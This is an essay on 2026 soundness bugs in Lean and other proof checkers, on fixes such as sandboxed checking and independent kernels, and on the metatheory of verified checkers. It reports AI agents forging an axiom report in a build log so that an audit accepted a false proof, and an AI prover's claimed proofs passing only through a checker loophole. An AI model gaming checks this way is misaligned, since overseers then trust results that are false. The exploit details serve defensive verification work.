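On July 22 the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, released a fix for bug 14484 in Lean's public issue tracker. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It concerned *opaque* declarations, whose values the kernel checks once and never unfolds. Such a value has to make sense on its own, so it must not mention a local variable left over from another argument. The kernel checked this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations.

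A Lean file can run its own programs while Lean compiles it. Only such a program could exploit the bug, and only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), malicious programs running there already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug did not enable a new kind of attack.

The next bug, #14576, was more serious. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. Under the conjecture, if we start with any positive whole number N and repeatedly replace it by N/2 when it is even and 3N + 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. The file contained no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

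The fault was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, such as a tree that contains a list of trees. To work out the induction rule for a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a special version of "list" just for these trees. A parameter that no constructor mentioned disappeared in this step, so the kernel never checked the expression that the user had supplied for it. A proof could exploit this by supplying a nonsensical expression. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes this as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. Lean's front end, which turns source code into kernel terms, does check these expressions, so a file had to bypass it by sending the declaration directly to the kernel.

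Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not confirm that a *projection*, which extracts one field from a structure, named the right type. The file put a projection with the wrong type name where the official kernel did not check.

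Bugs in two different checkers do not usually combine like this, because each checker would normally reject the step that the other wrongly accepts. Here, one checker ignored part of the file, so that part could contain anything the other checker would accept. A second checker therefore protects better against accidents than against someone looking for bugs in both.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like this one.

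### More bugs in August and September

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July. In one of the other three, the kernel did not detect that some universe expressions could stand for the universe of propositions. Another allowed a user's names to clash with names the kernel generates for nested types. The last was in Lean's module system, which controls what one file can access from another.

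Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported that OpenAI's internal models had found three more ways to derive a contradiction. One involved proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Because of this rule, the kernel must not let anyone extract data from a proof. For example, "There is an even number above 0" has one proof that uses 2 and another that uses 4. These proofs are equal, so if we could extract the number from each, we would get 2 = 4.

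The kernel therefore tests whether something is a proposition before it allows a projection. It did this by calculating the expression's type and checking whether it was the universe of propositions. If the calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not being a proposition, when it should have rejected the expression. Nanoda also accepted the false proof, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The proof exploited the same mistake in both checkers, whereas Kumar's file had needed a different bug in each.

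In the second route, the kernel gave inconsistent answers about equality, although no single answer was wrong. Lean's incomplete equality test can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found to be equal, so once A, B and C were in one group, it would confirm that A equals C. This was true, but the kernel could not have confirmed it before grouping them. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer each time, and a carefully built file could make the kernel generate an induction rule that did not match its own type. The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of equality questions and their answers.

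The third was in Lean's runtime, which the official kernel relies on. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter was a signed 32-bit integer, so creating more than about two billion references to an object could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could corrupt the kernel's data badly enough to yield a proof of falsehood. Nanoda does not use this runtime, so it was not affected.

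Lean's developers also had to worry about GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers. Some older versions of GMP give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of them. Lean now requires a newer version.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that Selsam's three bugs all need deliberately constructed input. Ordinary Lean code would not trigger them by accident, but anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source has to take them seriously. The release also adds checks that fix no known bug. For example, the kernel now checks the types of the induction rules it generates, which it used to install unchecked.

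### Failures outside the kernel

A false result can also get through when the kernel makes no mistake. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug connected with `apply?`, a command that suggests theorems to use. A proof could contain a gap and still appear to compile. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three of the successes claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, to this bug.

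Lean's axiom report exposes such gaps. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) checked every successful proof this way in tests on 659 university competition problems. With the larger of two search budgets, the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve 18 problems when it wrote whole proofs at once, but the audit removed eight of them. When a tree search guided the same model, the audit removed 19 proofs. All successful proofs from two other provers passed. The failures involve only one model and one bug, but they suggest that a better search can find more loopholes as well as more proofs.

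The audit itself can fail. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a project that uses Lean to certify flight controllers, originally read the axiom report from the log Lean produces when it compiles a file. But a file can print its own messages to that log, including a forged report, and during a review, AI agents got the audit to accept a proof of falsehood. The project now gets the list of axioms directly from Lean. It also regularly adds a false axiom to check that the audit rejects it.

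Compiled code caused another failure. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug that the security company found in Lean while testing a code-review tool based on GPT-5.6. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. For an astronomically large starting position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof that used both versions could show that the two strings were equal, and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The axiom report for this proof lists an extra axiom that allows compiled evaluation, which would have warned a user who read the report.

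### Bugs in simpler checkers

HOL and Metamath have much simpler kernels than Lean, but they have had soundness bugs too. An early version of HOL omitted a check on definitions. Suppose we define a constant c as "any two objects of type A are equal", where A can be any type. The type of c is just "truth value", which doesn't mention A, so the same c is true when A has one member and false when A has two. HOL systems now require every type variable in a definition to appear in the type of the new constant.

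Isabelle/HOL had a subtler problem with definitions, which Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described in 2015. A user could declare a constant, define a new type that depended on it, and then define the constant in terms of the new type. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but the check did not follow dependencies that went through a type. The developers have since corrected it.

Speed also caused trouble in Isabelle. To use several processors, Isabelle can continue with a theorem while its proof is still running, on the promise that the proof will finish. In a Hacker News discussion started by RebelPotato, one contributor relays an anecdote that the first version of this design accepted a proof that relied on its own promise. Another contributor found soundness bugs in a couple of major Metamath verifiers, although a verifier does little more than substitute symbols. The contributor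 thinks this happened because few people use Metamath and even fewer read the verifiers' code.

Isabelle's small kernel also doesn't ensure that users understand what they see. Schmalz pointed out on the Isabelle mailing list that users can configure the parser to read "False" as "True", and so appear to have proved a falsehood.

### Are strong axioms to blame?

People often say that checkers fail because of expressive features rather than strong axioms. The table sorts the cases by where the fault was. "Core rules" covers variables, substitution and definitions, which almost every checker needs in some form.

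| Location | Case | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | None | |
| Core rules | Opaque declarations in Lean (#14484) | No check for stray local variables |
| Core rules | Definitions in early HOL | No check for hidden type variables |
| Core rules | Definitions in Isabelle/HOL | Circularity check ignored types |
| Added kernel features | Nested types in Lean (#14576) | Unused parameters not checked |
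| Added kernel features | Universe expressions in Lean | Possible propositions not recognised |
| Added kernel features | Projections in Lean and nanoda | Stuck calculation treated as "no" |
| Added kernel features | Projections in nanoda | Name of the type not checked |
| Added kernel features | Stored equalities in Lean | Answers depended on earlier questions |
| Added kernel features | Parallel proofs in Isabelle | A proof could rely on itself |
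| Runtime | Reference counts in Lean | Counter could overflow |
| Runtime | String function in Lean | Compiled code disagreed with the definition |
| Surrounding tools | `apply?` in Lean | Gap not reported as an error |
| Surrounding tools | Audit of a build log | File could forge the report |

The evidence supports the half of the claim about axioms. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the axiom of choice or from inaccessible cardinals, and the developers fixed every Lean bug without weakening Lean's axioms. Metamath shows why this is to be expected. The same program checks proofs in PA and in ZFC, so switching from ZFC to the weaker PA doesn't remove any bugs in the program.

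Expressive features explain only some of the failures. Many of Lean's bugs involve nested types, projections or universes, which simpler logics lack. But the missing check in #14484 was on local variables, and nearly every logic has variables. Lean's stored equalities and Isabelle's parallel proofs were there for speed and did not let users express anything new. How much work the kernel does is probably a better guide to risk than how expressive its logic is.

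Strength matters a little, since universes give Lean some of its strength and one of the bugs was in the code that compares them. A weaker type theory could leave that code out, but ZFC doesn't need it either and is nearly as strong as Lean's theory.

The number of bugs found in each system is poor evidence either way. Lean has many more users than Metamath, and in 2026 OpenAI and others used powerful models to search it for bugs. The contributor who found the Metamath bugs distinguishes between bugs that users run into by doing something unusual and bugs that turn up only when someone looks for them. Both kinds are found more often in a popular system. Lean 3's clean record also dates from before AI models could search this way.

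### How much belongs in the kernel

Soon after the false Collatz disproof, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argued in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean and Rocq put too much into their kernels. Paulson objects to the kernel handling inductive types and recursive functions, since other systems construct these from simpler principles outside it. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs and that another might turn up tomorrow.

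The factorial function shows how such a construction works. Its usual definition is recursive:

0! = 1
(n + 1)! = (n + 1) · n!

A HOL system can get the same function without a built-in rule for recursion. It takes the smallest set of pairs that contains (0, 1) and, whenever it contains (n, m), also contains (n + 1, (n + 1) · m). It then proves that each n is paired with exactly one m, and defines n! as that m. The two equations above become theorems. An untrusted program does all this and sends every step to the kernel. If the program has a bug, some step fails and the user gets an error message. In Lean, by contrast, a bug in the kernel's code for inductive types can produce a false theorem.

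Defenders of the larger kernels reply that people want definitions they can run. The set of pairs determines what 10! is but does not give a way to calculate it. A HOL system has to derive the value step by step, while Lean's kernel can evaluate the function directly. Isabelle can avoid this derivation by exporting definitions as ordinary programs, but the result of running one is a theorem only if one also trusts the export and the compiler.

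They also point to the number of independent checkers. Lean keeps its proofs as objects that other programs can check, while HOL Light normally discards the steps of a proof. De Moura argues in the postmortem that independent checking still works, because the Collatz file needed a separate bug in each of two checkers to pass.

This argument does not require a large kernel, though. Metamath Zero has a small verifier and also produces certificates that anyone can recheck. Lean's history supports Paulson on nested types. Lean 3 translated them into simpler types before they reached the kernel, but Lean 4 moved the code that handles them into the kernel, where the Collatz file exploited it. For proofs from an untrusted machine, the case for moving this code out again is strong. The case for removing evaluation is weaker, because many proofs that depend on large calculations would become impractically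 long.

### Checking in a separate process

A user can avoid many of these failures by not running the kernel in the same process as the untrusted file. The Lean FRO's tool for this is called comparator, and Lean FRO's *About* dates its launch to June 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. The user writes a trusted file with the theorem's statement and definitions, and chooses which axioms to allow.
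2. Comparator compiles the untrusted file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's programs can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data, which contain no programs that could run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the exported theorem with the trusted one, checks the axioms, and runs the kernel on the exported proof. The user can have it run nanoda as well.

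This procedure defeats #14484, the clash of names, and the bug in the module system, because all three depend on a malicious program running alongside the kernel. It also catches hidden gaps and proofs that rely on compiled evaluation, since both need an extra axiom. A forged log makes no difference, because comparator does not rely on the log.

Comparator cannot protect against an exported proof that exploits the kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that #14576 and the bug with universe expressions both worked even against comparator. Comparator also cannot check whether the user's trusted file states the intended theorem.

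### Using several kernels

The Lean FRO announced "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release. The Hindustan Times article explains why cross-checking helps, and says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The record from 2026 gives a mixed answer:

| Bug | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested types (#14576) | Affected | Not affected, though an old version had a bug that the file combined with it | Affected |
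| Stuck calculation | Affected | Affected | Probably not affected |
| Stored equalities | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |
| Reference counts | Affected | Not affected | Not reported, but uses the same runtime |

Nanoda would have caught most of these bugs. Lean4Lean, which derives from the official code, also had the bug involving nested types. Even separately written checkers may share mistakes, because programmers who are unsure what a Lean kernel should do tend to look at the official one.

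Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that software cannot end the need for trust. They take what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" as evidence against the whole approach. They fear that one false lemma in a shared library would make every statement provable, and that nobody would notice it among millions of lines of machine-written code.

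They overstate parts of their argument. They claim that a user must trust the AI model that produced a proof, but the kernel checks the proof whatever its source. They also attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz file to blind spots it shared with Lean, but the two bugs were unrelated. The stuck calculation, which they do not discuss, would have been a better example. A false lemma in a library is a real danger, but it need not stay hidden. After fixing a kernel bug, developers can recheck the whole library with the corrected kernel, and a lemma that depended on the bug will fail.

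The Lean Kernel Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. In late November 2026 its tests included 97 such proofs. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept none, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean, though some of the 27 decline many of the tests. The other nine accept between one and six each, 29 in total. At least 16 of those 29 errors are on tests about nested inductive types, which agrees with Paulson's view of where the risk lies.

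A perfect score means a checker avoids the mistakes people have already thought of, because the tests would not include a new kind of exploit. The Arena also tests only the kernel's part of the job, because its input is a file of exported proofs. Breitner, who runs the Arena, called it "only one puzzle piece" in the Zulip Chat Archive. A checker with a perfect score can still run on a faulty runtime, or inside a pipeline that reads a forged report.

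### Translating inductive types away

Breitner's lean-inductive-models goes back towards Lean 3's way of handling inductive types. It looks for a *model* of a complicated type, meaning an explicit definition, in a simpler theory, that behaves as required, instead of trusting the rules a kernel generates for the type.

For example, we can define the natural numbers as lists, which makes them safe if lists are safe. The lists are built from a type with only one object, called a token. The number 0 is the empty list, and the successor of a list is the same list with one more token, so 3 is a list of three tokens. Induction on numbers becomes induction on lists, and we can prove everything we could have proved with a built-in type of natural numbers.

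Nested types need an extra step. For a tree that contains a list of trees, we can first define trees and lists of trees together as two types that aren't nested, then replace the pair with something simpler. If a declaration's rules contradict each other, no model can satisfy them, so the construction fails. A bug in the translation should usually make the construction fail too, as with the construction of recursive functions in HOL.

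The method has already caught real exploits. An OpenAI agent built two attacks on the kernel's stored equalities, and lean-inductive-models and nanoda both rejected them. In the Arena, lean-inductive-models also rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. The additional safety takes little extra time, since lean-inductive-models checks Mathlib in 36.0 minutes, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel.

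But inductive types are only one part of Lean's theory. The translated proof still needs a checker that handles the simpler theory's rules for equality, universes and proof irrelevance. The program is also written in Lean and so relies on Lean's runtime. *Lean4Less* (Vaishnav, 2025) simplifies a different part of the theory, though its main stated purpose is to make Lean's libraries available to other systems. It replaces some of the equalities that Lean's kernel recognises automatically with explicit proofs in the certificate. A kernel for the smaller theory could omit the code for those equalities but would have to check longer proofs.

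## Proving the checker correct, and the theory that takes

Tests and extra kernels catch only the faults triggered by the inputs people run. A proof that a checker is correct would cover every possible input, including certificates built to attack it. Logicians call the theory in which such a proof is carried out the *metatheory*, and anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the metatheory too. Depending on what "correct" means, the metatheory can be far weaker than the theory the program checks, or it may have to go beyond it.

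### Two theorems about one program

Suppose someone writes a program that checks proofs in ZFC. We could try to prove either of these statements:

- *Faithfulness*: whenever the program accepts a certificate for a sentence φ, the certificate contains a ZFC proof of φ.
- *Consistency*: ZFC does not prove 0 = 1.

A checker's faithfulness to its logic doesn't imply that the logic is consistent, or vice versa. Frege's logic is inconsistent, but one could still write a faithful checker for it. That checker would correctly accept a proof of 0 = 1, because such a proof exists in Frege's logic.

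Faithfulness is about finite strings. For a checker that reads numbered lines and accepts each one as an axiom or by modus ponens, we can show by induction on n that once it has accepted the first n lines, those lines form a proof. If it accepts the next line as an axiom, that line matches one on its list of axioms. If it accepts the line by modus ponens, it has found two earlier lines of the right form. In both cases, the longer list is still a proof. For a real program, the induction runs over the instructions that the processor executes, and each state of the machine is a long string of bits. The induction doesn't involve the infinite sets of ZFC, because the program only handles formulas about them.

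PA is more than enough for this argument. EFA is probably enough too, because a record of the program's run contains everything the induction refers to, which keeps the quantifiers bounded. Faithfulness is a Π1 sentence, since a counterexample would be one finite run that ends in a wrong acceptance. The metatheory therefore only has to be consistent for the faithfulness theorem it proves to be true.

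The consistency of ZFC is also Π1, but it is much harder to prove. By Gödel's second theorem, if ZFC is consistent, then neither ZFC nor any part of it, such as PA, can prove that consistency. The user has to assume it or prove it from a further assumption.

### From "T proves φ" to φ

A run of a faithful checker shows that a theory T proves φ, but the user usually wants to know whether φ is true. If φ is a Π1 sentence, the consistency of T is enough to conclude that it is, because any false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that can be verified in T. Let B be a weak base theory such as EFA, let T be ZFC, and let φ be Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose B proves "T proves φ", for instance by verifying a certificate line by line. If φ were false, some even number k above 2 would not be the sum of two primes. T would prove this by a finite calculation covering every way to split k into two numbers.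 T would then prove both φ and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

B can carry out this whole argument. The only delicate step is proving that T can do the calculation for every k. EFA can prove this because the calculation's length stays below a fixed tower of exponentials. So B plus the single axiom Con(T) proves φ. Someone who accepts EFA and the consistency of ZFC can therefore use ZFC's Π1 theorems without believing that its infinite sets exist.

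The first assumption needs some care, because "T proves φ" is a Σ1 sentence, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. If B were consistent but unsound, it might prove that a certificate exists when there is none. This problem does not arise when the checker has accepted an actual certificate.

In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories by elementary reasoning about finite strings. If he had succeeded, B would prove Con(T), and the extra axiom would be unnecessary. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out whenever T contains B.

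Consistency isn't enough for other kinds of sentence. For instance, the consistent theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" wrongly proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will halt. To accept a theorem about halting, the user needs a *reflection principle*, which states that whatever T proves is true, usually for a limited class of sentences. By the argument above, the reflection principle for Π1 sentences amounts to Con(T). The principle for Σ1 sentences is stronger, and it also covers Π2 sentences, because a proof in T that every m has a suitable n gives a proof for each particular m.

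Goodstein's theorem shows how much stronger the reflection principle for Σ1 sentences is than Con(PA). For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number. PA with the reflection principle added therefore proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which PA alone can't prove. Adding Con(PA) instead would not be enough, since a true Π1 axiom never makes a faster-growing function provably total.

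To cover all sentences of arithmetic, the principle has to be a scheme with one axiom, "if T proves φ, then φ", for each sentence φ. It can't be a single axiom because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all these sentences.

### Löb's theorem

It would be convenient if T could prove its own reflection principle. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't, except where this is useless: if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The theorem applies to the theories that Gödel's second theorem covers, and follows from it:

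1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let U be T with the extra axiom ¬φ.
2. U proves ¬φ, so U also proves that T does not prove φ.
3. T proves φ exactly when U is inconsistent, because deriving a contradiction from ¬φ is a way to prove φ. So U proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent. Therefore T proves φ.

Taking φ to be 0 = 1 recovers Gödel's theorem. A consistent theory T therefore cannot prove that everything a checker for T accepts is true. At most, T can prove that everything the checker accepts has a proof in T.

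Dan Willard found consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Their languages have subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication. They can express "x times y is z" as a statement about dividing z, but they don't prove that every two numbers have a product, and some don't even prove that every two numbers have a sum. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them because his argument builds long formulas and proofs from shorter ones, and these theories can't prove that the necessary code numbers exist. The versions that keep sums rule out only contradictions derived by a restricted kind of proof, which can't use general lemmas.

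The consistency proof is short because Willard adds an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. The hard part was showing that this axiom causes no contradiction. Such a theory is a poor base for a checker because it cannot prove that multiplication is always defined, which even Q can. Its proof of its own consistency also gives little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too.

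### Milawa's ladder of checkers

Jared Davis built Milawa, a theorem prover in the style of ACL2, for a doctoral thesis in 2009. It starts with a simple checker, A, that a person can inspect. Davis explains on the website Kookamara that A verifies a second checker, B, which verifies a third, C, and so on. Carneiro puts the number of steps at about a dozen.

Each new checker accepts larger steps than the one below. Suppose checker A needs several steps to get from p → q and q → r to p → r, while the next checker, B, needs one. To verify B, we prove that whenever B accepts a proof of a formula, A accepts some proof of the same formula. The argument shows that each of B's larger steps can be replaced with steps A accepts. We only need to know that this replacement always works, and don't have to carry it out, which could make a real proof enormously longer.

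The last checker on the ladder is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs. Davis used it to find the proofs about B, C and the rest, and wrote them out in a form that A could check. According to slides from a talk, on Kookamara (2011), the result comprised 13,000 theorems and 8 GB of files, and took 16 hours to check.

Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because the theorem about B is only about the existence of a proof in A, not about truth. Milawa does use a kind of reflection when it switches to B, since it accepts φ on the grounds that A has a proof of φ. But it applies this as a rule to particular formulas and never has to prove the general implication. If the logic's theorems about computation are true, the proof in A exists, so the switch adds no new theorems.

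The ladder does not prove its bottom level correct. In 2011 Davis wrote that the user still had to trust that the logic was sound, that the first checker was faithful to it, and that the Lisp system, the operating system and the hardware worked correctly. The argument for trusting the first checker was that it was short enough for people to read.

Magnus Myreen, who had separately verified a small Lisp system, joined Davis to fill most of these gaps. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, they used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel's source code is faithful to that logic. They combined this with a correctness proof for Jitawa, a Lisp system that includes a compiler and a garbage collector. The final theorem states that Milawa, running on Jitawa, prints only theorems that are true under the formal meaning of its logic. The kernel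 is about 2,000 lines of Lisp, and Jitawa is about 7,000 machine instructions (Myreen 2019, *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*). In the journal version, Davis and Myreen (2015) believed this was the most comprehensive evidence for any theorem prover's soundness up to then.

This result covers truth as well as faithfulness, which is possible because HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic. The user now has to trust HOL4 and its description of the processor, as well as the operating system and the chip. HOL4 is a larger program than Milawa's first checker and uses a stronger theory, but in return the evidence extends down to the machine code.

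### HOL in HOL, and Candle

Gödel's theorem is an obstacle to proving a logic sound within that same logic. John Harrison ran into this problem in 2006, when he used HOL Light to study its own kernel. Proving the logic sound requires a collection large enough to hold a copy of every type. HOL has an infinite type of individuals, functions on that type, functions on those functions, and so on. Each type is a finite number of steps up this sequence, so no single type is large enough to hold copies of them all.

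Harrison found two ways around this. One was to drop the axiom of infinity from the logic under study. All its types are then finite, and ordinary HOL can prove it sound, so HOL without infinity is consistent if we trust HOL. The other was to keep the axiom of infinity and add an axiom to the metatheory that provides a sufficiently large type. This shows that HOL is consistent if we trust the slightly stronger metatheory.

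Harrison's proof was about a model of the kernel, which he translated by hand from OCaml into HOL. Carneiro points out that nobody verified this translation and that it was not entirely trivial. The proof did not cover OCaml itself, so the trick of altering a theorem's strings still worked. The model also left out the rules for definitions, where early HOL and Isabelle/HOL had their soundness bugs.

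In 2014 Ramana Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to definitions, using HOL4. To get the extra strength they needed, they explicitly assumed that a suitable universe of sets exists. They also produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a version of the programming language ML with a verified compiler.

This work led to Candle, a complete clone of HOL Light. According to *Candle* (2025), every fact that the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the whole system, including the compiler, which runs inside Candle whenever the user types a command. This is hard to prove because HOL Light's users run their own programs in the same process as the kernel. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes the aim as staying as close as possible to the experience of using HOL Light.

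Candle's correctness proof is in HOL4, not in Candle itself, so a user of Candle trusts HOL4 for the correctness theorem, along with the assumption about sets. In 2019 Carneiro reported that the simpler kernel then available in CakeML couldn't handle many of the idioms in the compiler's correctness proof. The compiler's proof took about 14 hours to run at the time.

### MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

Kernels for dependent type theory are harder to verify because they evaluate terms as part of checking. In 1996 Bruno Barras used Coq (now Rocq) to verify a type checker for a simple core of Coq's theory. The core lacked inductive types, which the proof used, so the checker couldn't have checked its own verification.

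MetaRocq, which Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues began publishing around 2019, covers much more of Rocq. They proved that their type checker accepts only well-typed terms, and later that it accepts all of them, within the part of the theory they formalised. They worked in Rocq, with the added assumption that computation in the theory always terminates. Rocq can't prove this for a theory as strong as its own, because termination would imply consistency. They also assumed the properties they needed of Rocq's test for recursive definitions, which has had soundness bugs in the real kernel.

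MetaRocq's proof covers only the checker's source code. To run the checker, the user has to translate it into another language such as OCaml and trust that language's compiler. According to *Lean4Lean*, MetaRocq still can't check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features that the library uses. The MetaRocq project has nevertheless found a bug in how Rocq treats variables that a term doesn't mention.

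For Lean4Lean, Carneiro first wrote a checker that handles all of Mathlib and is now proving it correct in Lean. According to the January 2026 POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody has yet formalised the proof that Lean's theory is sound. Work on Lean4Lean can continue without that result because it mainly concerns faithfulness.

Proving that the checker always halts would be a problem because of Gödel's theorem and because computation in Lean does not always terminate. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found a short Lean term that runs forever. Lean4Lean avoids this problem by stopping with an error after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions. The checker is still faithful when it stops this way, and the limit is high enough for all of Mathlib.

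The main functions infer types, simplify terms and test whether terms are equal. Carneiro has proved that they meet their specifications when the list of known definitions and theorems stays fixed, subject to several gaps:

- The proof doesn't cover adding a new declaration to the list, which a checker has to do for every theorem.
- It doesn't cover inductive types or projections.
- It relies on the conjecture that a term has only one type, up to equality.
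- It relies on an assumption about stored data that is false.

Carneiro's 2019 thesis on Lean 3 presented the conjecture about types as a theorem, but the proof had an error. It assigned numbered levels to derivations and needed a substitution that combines levels 3 and 5 to stay at level 5, when the result can reach level 8. Carneiro still expects the conjecture to hold. The error doesn't affect the thesis's proof that the theory is sound, because that proof can avoid the faulty step.

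The false assumption was about a number that Lean stores with each expression to show whether it contains loose variables, so that the kernel doesn't have to search for them. Carneiro tried to prove that this number was always right and failed, because very deep expressions overflowed the space for it. When that happened, Lean signalled an error but carried on with the value 0, which means "no variables". Wrapping a universe variable in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) layers was enough to hide it, which made it possible to prove two different universes equal and derive a contradiction.

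The developers fixed this by making Lean crash on overflow. But Lean can still prove that the stored number is always below a fixed limit, which contradicts the verification's assumption that the number is correct for expressions of any depth. The verification therefore depends on an informal argument that no running program ever reaches an expression where the two conflict.

Lean4Lean follows the official C++ kernel closely, so a proof about Lean4Lean is good evidence about the kernel. But the proof doesn't yet cover the code for nested inductive types, where both checkers had the bug behind the false Collatz disproof.

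### Metamath Zero in Peano arithmetic

Carneiro's other project, Metamath Zero, uses the weakest metatheory of these systems. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) describes the processor in a logic equivalent to PA, and the project uses the same logic to define what a Metamath Zero proof is. The goal is to prove a theorem about the verifier's machine code.

Carneiro considered proofs at several levels, from a logical description of the code down to the manufacture of the chip. A proof about a particular chip design would help only people who have that chip, and most designs are secret. The x86 instruction set is public, and a program like Carneiro's C verifier needs only about 25 of its instructions. The specification also has to describe the system calls the program uses to read its input.

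The goal is to prove two theorems. The first states that on any input, the verifier terminates and prints nothing. The second states that if the verifier reports success, the input is a well-formed file of axioms and theorems, and every theorem in it is provable from its axioms.

The certificate's format appears in neither theorem. In the model, reading the certificate file can return any bytes, so the second theorem has to hold even for a misleading certificate. A verifier that always reports failure would satisfy both theorems, so a user also has to run the real verifier and see it succeed. Carneiro wants the verifier to accept the file that states the verifier's own correctness.

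Choosing PA has little downside in this design because the file supplies the axioms. The correctness theorem would be the same whether the file contains the axioms of PA or of ZFC, and would not include a claim that those axioms are consistent. One proof in PA would therefore cover checkers for every base theory in the series, from Q to ZFC and beyond.

Proving the theorem by hand for thousands of bytes of machine code would be tedious. Carneiro plans to use a compiler that produces a proof with each program. The compiler doesn't have to be correct, because the verifier checks its output. For instance, compilers use complicated algorithms to decide which values to keep in the processor's registers. Checking one assignment of registers is easy, even though proving the algorithm correct is hard.

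By 2026 the plan was well advanced but unfinished. In 2019 only the library for PA had proofs. It contained about 1,000 theorems on topics such as lists, finite sets and exponentiation, and the verifier checked them in 2 milliseconds. In July 2026 Carneiro's project page also listed proof files for the definition of Metamath Zero and for the x86 model, which is now the compiler's target. The file with the main theorem exists, but the theorem has not yet been proved. The proof will apply to only one executable, so other verifiers for the same format, such as mm0-zig, will need their own proofs.

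| System | Theorem | Metatheory | Level | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | It prints only true statements of its logic | HOL | Machine code | HOL4, processor model, operating system, chip |
| Harrison's HOL Light | The rules are sound, leaving out definitions | HOL with a larger type, or HOL for the logic without infinity | Model of the kernel | HOL Light, the hand translation, OCaml and everything below it |
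| Candle | Every exported fact is valid in HOL | HOL with an assumption about sets | Machine code | HOL4, processor model, operating system, chip |
| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly the well-typed terms of a large part of Rocq's theory | Rocq with an assumption about termination | Source code | Rocq, assumed test for recursion, compiler and everything below it |
| Lean4Lean | The main functions are correct for a fixed list of declarations | Lean with unproved assumptions, one of them false | Source code | Lean, the unverified parts, Lean's compiler and runtime |
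| Metamath Zero | Stated but not yet proved | PA | Machine code | Processor model, operating system and chip, once the proof exists |

### Is the argument circular?

A correctness proof is itself a formal proof, so some checker has to check it. The Hindustan Times article on the Riemann proof says that having one computer check another's work "sounds worryingly circular". The worry is most serious when a checker verifies itself, because a program that accepts everything would also accept a proof of its own correctness. Carneiro concedes that such a proof is a type of circular argument and that people must eventually inspect something directly. He concludes that the system should be as small as possible, because inspection works better on small programs.

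Even so, trying to verify a system is a good way to find its faults. People rarely prove a false theorem by accident, so when a program has a bug, the proof of its correctness tends to get stuck at the bug. This is how Carneiro found the overflow in Lean. An honest attempt at self-verification therefore gives some evidence about accidental errors, but it can't rule out a checker that someone has deliberately corrupted.

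Verification by an independent system is much stronger evidence. If Milawa has a bug and HOL4 still accepts the proof that Milawa has none, then HOL4, or the description of Milawa in HOL4, must also have a fault, and the proof must use that fault at exactly the point that hides the bug. This is unlikely to happen by chance if the two mistakes are unrelated.

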